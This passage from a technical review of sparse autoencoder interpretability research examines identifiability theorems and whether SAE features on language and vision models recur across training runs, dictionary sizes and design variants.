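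Chen and colleagues also propose a training algorithm called bias adaptation, which gives every hidden unit its own offset and a target for how often the unit should be active. Gradient descent updates the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Every 50 steps, the algorithm lowers the offsets of units that are active too often and raises those of units that are almost never active. In the version for language models, ten groups of units have targets from 10% to 0.1%, so that there are suitable units for both common features such as "cat" and rare ones such as "marmoset".

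The recovery guarantee applies to a simplified version in which all units share one fixed offset and the true atoms are random vectors. With high probability, at least one unit aligns with each true atom after a fixed number of training steps. The proof makes each unit's output so small that the units don't influence one another. Many units can therefore learn the same feature, so the SAE has to be very wide. If each observation has three equally strong features, the theorem requires more than n^2.5 units for n features, or about a million for 256 features. The simulation used only 2,048 units because its units did interact, and once one unit has learned a feature, training no longer pushes the others toward it.

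To test the algorithm on a real language model, Chen and colleagues checked whether different random seeds gave the same features. They trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using three seeds per method. Bias adaptation with groups gave more consistent features than TopK at a similar reconstruction error. However, they compared only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of units (about 200 or 33), ranked by how strong or distinctive their activations were. In three of the four comparisons, an ordinary penalty on the sum of the code entries, which has no recovery guarantee, gave even more consistent features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the theorem explains the consistency.

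### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues drop the true features from the definition altogether. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The model is nearly identifiable if there are tolerances ε_z and ε_D and a signed permutation Π, which reorders the entries and flips signs, such that

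‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

A researcher can test for near-identifiability by training an SAE twice and comparing the results. But the definition puts no limit on the tolerances, so any two SAEs with bounded codes satisfy it if the tolerances are large enough. The strength of a near-identifiability claim therefore depends on the tolerances reported with it.

The definition has separate conditions for the codes and the dictionary because one does not imply the other. Suppose both SAEs have learned exactly these four atoms in the plane:

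a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.89, 0.45), a₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The point (3, 3) equals 3a₁ + 3a₂, but also 2.24a₃ + 2.24a₄. One encoder could use a₁ and a₂ for every point in the plane, and another could use a₃ and a₄. Both would be continuous, equally sparse and equally accurate, but they would never activate the same atom. Nelson and colleagues extend this construction to any k from 2 up to the dimension of the data. They prove that such dictionaries exist but not that training tends to produce them, so the theorem alone doesn't justify their broader statement that SAEs are "highly unstable". It does show that comparing the dictionaries of two SAEs is not enough to establish that they activate the same atoms.

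### Restricted isometry on observed inputs

Restricted isometry would rule out these four atoms. The sets on which Nelson and colleagues require it consist of all the atoms that are active in at least one of two inputs. They measure how far such a set S is from orthogonal by

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S. Since all atoms have length 1, R(S) is also the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in the set, averaged over the set. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would be about 79/768, or 0.103.

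Going through all pairs of inputs would take too long, so the procedure takes one input and selects the 2k atoms to which the encoder responds most strongly, because these should be the most likely to overlap.

The positive theorem applies to two SAEs that satisfy this approximate restricted isometry with a constant δ below 1, reconstruct every input to within ε, and have active sets varied enough to isolate each atom. Their dictionaries and codes then agree within tolerances that go to zero as ε does. The proof intersects subspaces, as the classical proofs do. It matches each active set in one SAE with a set in the other that spans nearly the same subspace, then shows that when two sets share exactly one atom, their matching sets do too.

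After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues found an error while formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They had assumed that the codes for each active set vary enough, but the proof requires enough variation among inputs that also share an active set in the other SAE. They now assume that the codes for each active set have positive density throughout some region of k-dimensional space.

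The formal version also limits how large ε may be. For inputs of length 1, the limit cannot exceed about 1/(24√k), even if the atoms are perfectly orthogonal. With k = 40, that is 0.7% of the input's length. The theorem therefore does not cover the SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, which have mean squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179 and so typically miss by about 40% of the input's length.

### Three changes of design

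Nelson and colleagues change the standard TopK SAE in three ways:

- AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so codes can be negative and the SAE no longer needs separate atoms for opposite directions.
- iSAE adds R as a penalty during training, to push atoms that are active together towards orthogonality.
- iSAE-ME also replaces the encoder with one that takes five steps. Each step computes z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Sz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + E(x − b)), starting from zero. The learned matrix S lets the encoder correct its previous guess, for example by lowering one entry because another already explains the same part of the input.

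They first tested the designs on synthetic data with 4,096 known atoms in 768 dimensions. The atoms are independent random directions in one version and clustered in the other. The tables compare SAEs trained with different seeds. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. Code difference is the distance between the two codes relative to their average length. The OMP column gives the overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit computes the codes from the learned dictionaries.

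| Synthetic data | Squared error | R | Code overlap | Code difference | Overlap with OMP | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent atoms: TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Clustered atoms: TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.840 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
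| AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.637 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

The AbsTopK row for independent atoms shows the limitations of the one-step encoder most clearly. The two dictionaries are similar enough that matching pursuit activates 91% of the same atoms with both, but the SAEs' own encoders activate only 49% of the same atoms. The five-step encoder closes this gap. TopK does badly here partly because the synthetic codes take both signs, so a non-negative SAE would need twice as many atoms to represent them.

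The best SAE in this table has a reconstruction error of about 3% of the input's length, more than the theorem allows, yet it is almost perfectly stable. The theorem's limit on ε is evidently much stricter than necessary. Near-orthogonality may also matter less than the theorem implies, since for clustered atoms the most stable SAE also has the highest R.

The results look very different on real activations, taken from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model.

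| Real activations | Squared error | R | Code overlap | Code difference | Overlap with OMP | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2: TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
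| AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

The five-step encoder still gives the lowest reconstruction error, but now also the least stable dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, its dictionary similarity is 0.797, compared with 0.813 for plain TopK. Its code overlap is also slightly lower, although the codes differ less in size. Allowing negative codes is the only change that improves every measure of stability on both models. On Pythia-160M, the orthogonality penalty brings R close to the value for random directions but lowers code overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, it raises code overlap.

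Nelson and colleagues blame training, which may end in different local optima, and add that the SAEs may be too small. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of 40 atoms. If about 15% of their squared length remains unexplained even in the best case, many dictionaries may fit almost equally well, and a more flexible encoder gives training more ways to reach them.

Single features detected known concepts about equally well in all four designs, with average accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

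### Frequent features first

If a network has more features than an SAE has units, the SAE cannot learn them all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it should learn the most frequent ones, and that this explains why SAEs of different sizes disagree. They postulate that every activation is exactly Az(x), where A is a dictionary of M atoms that satisfies a form of restricted isometry, and z(x) is a non-negative code with at most K active entries.

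Their first theorem concerns dictionaries that describe every activation exactly, and assumes that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under this assumption, no other dictionary, however large, can use fewer than K atoms per input, because finitely many subspaces of lower dimension cannot cover a K-dimensional one. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them for some input. The true dictionary is the only one with M atoms and at most K active at a time.

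Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the two together. The new word shortens the usual description, but if it replaces "tree" and "sidewalk", describing a tree alone takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

The recovery principle, their second theorem, allows for small dictionaries and reconstruction errors. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most frequent. A dictionary of size m whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers every feature with

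pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

for some constant C. Any two features must sometimes occur without each other, which is a much weaker condition than the 1/√n of Chen and colleagues. But the SAE must use the correct K.

If feature frequencies fall like 1/i², the theorem guarantees only that an SAE with m units recovers on the order of √m features, or around 64 for 4,096 units. If they fall like 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, it guarantees almost nothing unless the SAE has enough units for nearly all features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

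They tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on 90 million texts and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that features in small SAEs reappear in all larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 units, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. Comparing atoms by the correlation between their activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More frequent features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

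The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are frequent in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five selections of the texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Each pair of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. For PCA, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

Matches like these cannot be due to chance, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. PCA is a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate two principal components with similar variances, so poor agreement is only weak evidence about whether atoms exist. The results are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between two runs, because their SAEs were much larger and so contained many more rare features.

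### Parents, children and splitting

Hierarchical concepts violate the requirement that any two features sometimes occur without each other, because a child such as "country" never occurs without its parent "noun". The atom for "country" can then absorb any multiple of the atom for "noun", as the earlier example showed.

Peng and colleagues point out that if this multiple is negative, both code entries remain nonzero for exactly the same words, so only the directions are ambiguous. A positive multiple could make the "noun" entry zero for some countries. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent, in which case any positive multiple would make some entries negative, which their SAEs don't allow. Under further conditions, their third theorem guarantees that a large enough SAE recovers the activation patterns of frequent parents and their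 children, but not that it recovers their directions.

This helps explain two problems with SAEs. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. In absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some of its examples, because the atom of a narrower feature already includes the broad feature's direction.

Suppose an SAE has only one unit for "pet", "dog" and "cat". That unit's atom will be mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and it will be active for every pet. With two units, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Each animal still needs only one active unit, but no unit is active for all pets. With three units, each concept can have its own, so one unit is again active for every pet.

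Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words that begin with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words for which a unit was active in the Gemini SAEs.

| Hidden units in the SAE | Unit | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a- | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | a- | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | ab- | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | a- | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
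| 131,072 | ab- | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the SAE with 2,048 units, the atom for "ab-" contains a sizeable part of the direction for "a-", so the "a-" unit can stay inactive for most "ab-" words. At 131,072 units that part is gone, and the atoms for the various "a" beginnings are almost orthogonal, with a median cosine of 0.008, down from 0.144 at about 32,000 units. To separate each atom into its components, Peng and colleagues treated the features of the largest SAE as the true ones, so they could not tell from this analysis whether an even larger SAE would split those features again.

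Their third prediction is that the largest SAEs recover parents and children together. They tested this on three sets of labelled hierarchies (word beginnings, cities and biological species), choosing the best-matching unit for each concept. Average accuracy was highest at about 65,000 or 131,000 units at every level of the hierarchies. But the SAEs of these two sizes also had 128 active units per text, compared with 32 or 64 for the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs 128 active units, the temporary loss of the "a-" feature disappeared. The loss may therefore have come from too few active units rather than too small a dictionary, which would agree with what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data.

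### Which assumptions have support from real activations

The theorems depend on assumptions about the activations, and researchers have checked only some of these.

| Assumption | Needed by | Evidence from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are exact sparse sums of atoms | Chen and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Postulated |
| Very small reconstruction error | Nelson and colleagues | Measured, and far too large |
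| Atoms active together are nearly orthogonal | Nelson and colleagues | Good on average, worst case unknown |
| Features rarely occur together | Chen and colleagues | Unlikely, given the hierarchies in embedding models |
| Every combination of K features occurs | Peng and colleagues, first theorem | Unlikely for the same reason |
| The SAE uses the right number of active units | Peng and colleagues, recovery principle | Unknown, and results change with this number |

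In their largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of features that behave like parent and child, including "music" and "jazz". If "jazz" never occurs without "music", some combinations of features are impossible, and the assumptions of their uniqueness theorem fail. Their hierarchical theorem avoids this problem but gives up the uniqueness of the directions. This matters to anyone who wants to add an atom to a model's activations to change its behaviour, because the added direction may include an unknown amount of the parent concept.

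The postulate of exact sparse sums is harder to test directly, so Peng and colleagues test its consequences. The best evidence for it so far is that features persist across sizes and data sets. This evidence is indirect, since SAEs could also agree because they share an architecture and training objective. The tests used embedding models, which represent a whole text in one vector. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next, which consists of the activations that a language model passes from layer to layer.

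## Whether sparse autoencoder features recur across training runs

No uniqueness theorem covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as researchers train them, so only experiments can show whether a second training run would produce the same features. Published results range from 30% of features recurring to a similarity score of 0.82 out of 1. This gap comes partly from real differences between SAEs and partly from how researchers measure recurrence.

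### Pairing the features of two SAEs

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so a comparison of two SAEs has to start by pairing their features. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two features' atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of the first SAE with the most similar feature in the second, even if that feature is already paired with another.

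Suppose two SAEs, A and B, have three features each, with these cosines:

```
        B1      B2      B3
A1     0.95    0.30    0.10
A2     0.80    0.20    0.15
A3     0.10    0.25    0.75
```

Many studies call a feature shared if its cosine similarity with its partner is at least 0.7. Nearest-neighbour matching from A to B counts all three of A's features as shared, because A1 and A2 are both nearest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, and only two of these pairs reach the threshold. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A also counts two, since nothing in A resembles B2.

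The choice of matching rule matters little in real SAEs of equal size, where Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of recurring features with both rules. The Hungarian algorithm is much slower, however, because its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. If two perpendicular atoms are rotated by 45 degrees, each new atom is an equal mixture of the old ones and has a cosine of 0.707 in absolute value with both. Such a mixture would count as shared if the signs also agree. An equal mixture of three perpendicular atoms would not, because its cosine with each is only 0.58.

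Most studies compare only the atoms, which determine what a unit adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also compare the encoder directions, which determine when a unit becomes active. They count a feature as shared only if both comparisons match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

### From two runs to ninety-six

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 units shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

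If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, and a single comparison cannot distinguish those that rarely recur from those missing once by chance.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often each feature recurs across training runs. A team at the company T-Tech trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 units, 64 of them active at a time, and was trained on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, the team counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most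 5%.

By this definition, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. These figures are somewhat uncertain because another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size without explaining the difference.

The results also vary with the layer and the model. With 16,384 units, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, and at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2 2B it was about 1%. The effect of dictionary size was inconsistent. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, going from 16,384 to 65,536 units raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%, while at layer 4 of GPT-2 the same change lowered it from 22% to 9%. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more active units both reduced the overlap on Pythia. The T-Tech team also found that more active units reduced stability on GPT-2,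 raising the unstable share from 5% with 32 active units to 12% with 80.

### An average in place of a count

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can be highly consistent and that researchers should routinely report consistency. They measure it by matching features from different runs one-to-one and taking the mean absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, like the dictionary similarity that Nelson and colleagues use. TopK SAEs with 16,384 units scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M, and those with 65,536 units scored 0.79 on Gemma-2 2B.

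A score of 0.82 is an average cosine over pairs of features, not the share of features that recur. If 70% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, the average would also be about 0.82. In the Pythia experiment, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% had one above 0.7. Song and colleagues selected the settings that gave the highest score for each type of SAE, so their results show what is attainable. A researcher who chose settings by reconstruction error might get less consistent features.

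To check whether cosine similarity reflects similarity in meaning, they had a language model describe both features in a pair and rate how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 on average, while pairs in the lower ranges scored between 1.7 and 4.1.

Rare features lower the average. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia, Song and colleagues grouped the pairs by how often their features were active:

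| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This fits the prediction of Peng and colleagues that SAEs learn frequent features first. Weighting features by their activity would give a higher score than counting them equally. But frequency does not fully explain which features recur, since Paulo and Belrose found that a significant number of features without a partner were active more often than features that all nine runs shared.

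The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. A ReLU SAE sets negative code entries to zero and penalizes the sum of the rest to encourage sparsity. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. The T-Tech team found the same on GPT-2, where 81% of ReLU features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity. But Song and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs scored lowest of all the types they tested, with 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma.

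Dead units may explain much of this. A dead unit is never active, so its atom is unlikely to match one in another run. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more dead and very rare features than their TopK SAEs, and that these features lowered the score. The T-Tech team used an extra loss that gives dead units a training signal. Nobody has tested whether this difference is enough to reverse the ranking.

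Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with k active units, and its encoder recovers every k-sparse code from the corresponding reconstruction, then by Hillar and Sommer's theorem its dictionary is unique, given enough data. Real SAEs are far less accurate, and trained on far less data, than the theorem requires. In a simulation with 16 atoms in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs reached a mean cosine of 0.97 with the true atoms, while ReLU SAEs reached 0.63. The ReLU result is hardly evidence of any recovery, because the nearest of 16 random directions in eight dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of almost 0.7 with a given atom.

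Another of their simulations shows that two runs can both recover the true features and still disagree with each other. There were 80 true features, and each SAE had 160 units. The mean cosine similarity was 0.95 between learned and true features, but only 0.77 between runs. The first figure includes only the best match for each true feature, while the second also includes the 80 spare units. Low agreement between large SAEs may therefore come partly from spare units.

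### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the dictionary size can alter the features more than changing the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units, to find out whether a larger SAE only splits a smaller one's features into finer ones or also finds new ones.

Leask and colleagues inserted single features from the SAE with 1,536 units into the one with 768 and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features whose nearest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Features above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. The T-Tech team took its threshold from this result. Leask and colleagues used 0.4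 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the threshold can differ between models even when the technique is the same.

Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest atoms in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. When this feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29.

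Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six units can have one for each colour and each shape, and needs two active units to represent a blue square. With nine units, it can have one for every combination, and needs only one active unit. A loss that rewards sparse codes therefore favours a single unit for "blue square" over separate units for "blue" and "square", even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

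To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large one. The second SAE approximated each atom with about four of its own 2,304 atoms. The atom for "Einstein", for example, broke down into parts that included those for scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

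The parts are clearly related to the atoms, but they explained only 55% of the atoms' variance. The "Einstein" atom may therefore include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general concepts covers. The results are good evidence that no single dictionary size is the natural one, but weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the units the network uses.

### Why the published figures differ

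| Source | SAEs | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 units | one-to-one partner, cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and atom | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 units | the same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 units | mean cosine of one-to-one pairs | 0.82 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,384 units | nearest atom at 0.7 or above, averaged over 95 runs | about 75% |
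| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | the same | nearest atom at 0.7 or above in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, 1,536 units against 768 | nearest atom in the smaller SAE at 0.7 or above | 57% |

The GPT-2 figures of 75% and 52% describe the same SAEs, and the second is 23 percentage points lower only because it requires a feature to appear in nearly every run. The 75% figure is the fairer one to compare with Paulo and Belrose's result, because both give the chance that a feature from one run appears in another.

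The two Pythia experiments used the same language model but differed in almost every other respect, including the quantity they measured. Paulo and Belrose trained larger SAEs on the output of a feed-forward layer, while Song and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream and chose their settings for consistency. We cannot determine from these experiments how much each difference contributes. The 30% for Llama is weak evidence about Llama itself, since its SAEs were also four times as large as those for Pythia.

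When the two SAEs differ in size, the direction of comparison matters too. Leask and colleagues looked for features of a larger SAE in a smaller one, which has no room for all of them. Peng and colleagues looked for features of a small SAE in all the larger ones and found about 70% of them. Both results could hold for the same SAEs, because a larger SAE can keep most of the old features and add many new ones.

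### What unstable features contribute

In the 96 runs on GPT-2, stable features mattered more than unstable ones to both the SAE and the language model. The T-Tech team switched off random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large. The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and the unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger sets removed about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction far more. It also damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions far more when the team put the reconstruction back into the model.

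Unstable features therefore contribute little on average. A rare feature could still matter a great deal in the few texts where it is active, and an average over ordinary text would not show this.

Automatic descriptions suggest that many unstable features detect specific letter sequences, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often respond to whole expressions, such as "so as to". Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

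As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Most of the early disagreement seems to come from unfinished training, and removing the rest would probably require a different training method.

The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable. Many features still received descriptions that predicted their activations well. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned than a good description is.

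### Different atoms in the same subspace

A feature may be missing from the new SAE either because the SAE did not capture the information at all or because it represented the same information with different atoms, as in the 45-degree rotation.

The T-Tech team looked for evidence of the second by comparing the subspaces that the unstable atoms span. They measured the effective rank of each set of atoms, which is roughly the number of dimensions the set fills. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable atoms and 620 for stable ones, out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run described the unstable atoms in other runs almost as well as their own.

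However, 500 dimensions are most of the space, and even a random subspace of that size would contain 65% of an atom's squared length on average. A linear classifier that the team trained to recognise unstable atoms by their direction is more convincing evidence. It worked about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on, so unstable atoms are concentrated in the same region of activation space each time.

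A simulation shows how features can fail to recur across runs. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. Each observation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run, but the features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Those features are difficult to recover because they violate the spark condition, so an observation with two of them active has more than one equally sparse code.

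Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the result, even in this simulation. A cosine of at least 0.7 covers about a quarter of the directions in a plane, so if another run had spread 20 atoms around the plane, nearly every atom would have had a match. A match rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned atoms mixed the plane with other directions, or that each run put very few atoms in it.

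The team could still partly recover the 20 true atoms from the data. They took observations with exactly one active unstable unit, subtracted what the stable units explained, and clustered the remainders, each of which should be close to a single true atom from the plane. However, this procedure requires knowing the number of atoms, and putting the recovered atoms into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

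Some concepts may have no preferred atoms. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid bases, so different runs should be expected to produce different ones. Days of the week are a plausible example. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 features traces out a cycle for the weekday names.

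Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a plane. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every day exactly, with non-negative codes and at most two active units. Rotating all three atoms by the same angle keeps the reconstruction exact. If two runs differ by a 60-degree rotation, each atom has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest match in the other run, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. With four atoms 90 degrees apart, nearest matches are never more than 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.707 and all four features would count as shared. The two SAEs represent the days equally well in either case, so the fair comparison is between the planes their atoms span.

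This argument explains why some instability is not a failure, but it applies only to concepts that have several dimensions. The T-Tech team does not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose a more stable type of SAE, though this usually reduces accuracy. In the comparison on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each unit, offered a better compromise. With 93 active units, they explained as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, and 4% of their features were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK.

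**Pooling** uses several runs to build one SAE. The T-Tech team collected the atoms from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about two million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On standard benchmarks, it was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single feature but slightly worse on two tests of removing chosen information from the model.

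A modest number of runs is enough, but each requires a full training. The selection also favours whatever this kind of SAE tends to learn, including any mistakes that all the runs share. Some of the selected features became less reproducible again during the final training, apparently because the less stable directions improved reconstruction.

**Ensembling** keeps all the features instead. According to the T-Tech paper, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) combine independently initialised SAEs through bagging, which joins their dictionaries, or boosting, which generally means training each new model on the earlier ones' errors. Joining eight dictionaries makes a feature less likely to be missing, but gives a researcher eight times as many features to examine, including many near-duplicates.

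Archetypal SAEs, from Fel and colleagues (2025), tie the atoms to archetypes derived from the training data, so different runs can diverge less. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what the SAE can represent. Fel and colleagues tested the method on vision models, and the T-Tech team could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried it on language model activations.

**Ordered SAEs** are meant to give features a fixed order, which is otherwise arbitrary. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that includes the reconstruction error from the first unit alone, from the first two, and so on, each with a chosen weight. Early units therefore have to be useful by themselves, and later ones fill in what is missing. The method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which do the same for a few groups of units.

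Wang and colleagues state that if k-sparse codes are unique and the true features differ in frequency, the best solution is the true dictionary, ordered by frequency. The proof has a gap. Suppose two features of strength 1 never occur together and their atoms are 60 degrees apart. With the true dictionary, the error on the second feature is 1 using the first unit alone and 0 using both units. If the SAE instead codes the second feature with the first unit at strength 0.5, the error is 0.75 either way. These wrong codes therefore have a lower weighted error whenever the error from the first unit alone gets more than 75% of the weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar effect in SAEs with too few active units. The theorem would need at least a condition on the weights.

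Ordered SAEs nevertheless did well in a simulation with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.81 with the true atoms and 0.66 with each other, compared with 0.48 and 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The ordinary SAEs were thus more similar to each other than to the true atoms, which suggests that different runs had some of the same errors. In a smaller simulation, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as TopK SAEs and had a larger reconstruction error.

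On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 units, the ordered SAEs kept their features in a much more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs. Their early features were also more stable, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features, and the ordered SAEs were less stable over the whole dictionary. They also had slightly higher reconstruction errors and took more computation to train.

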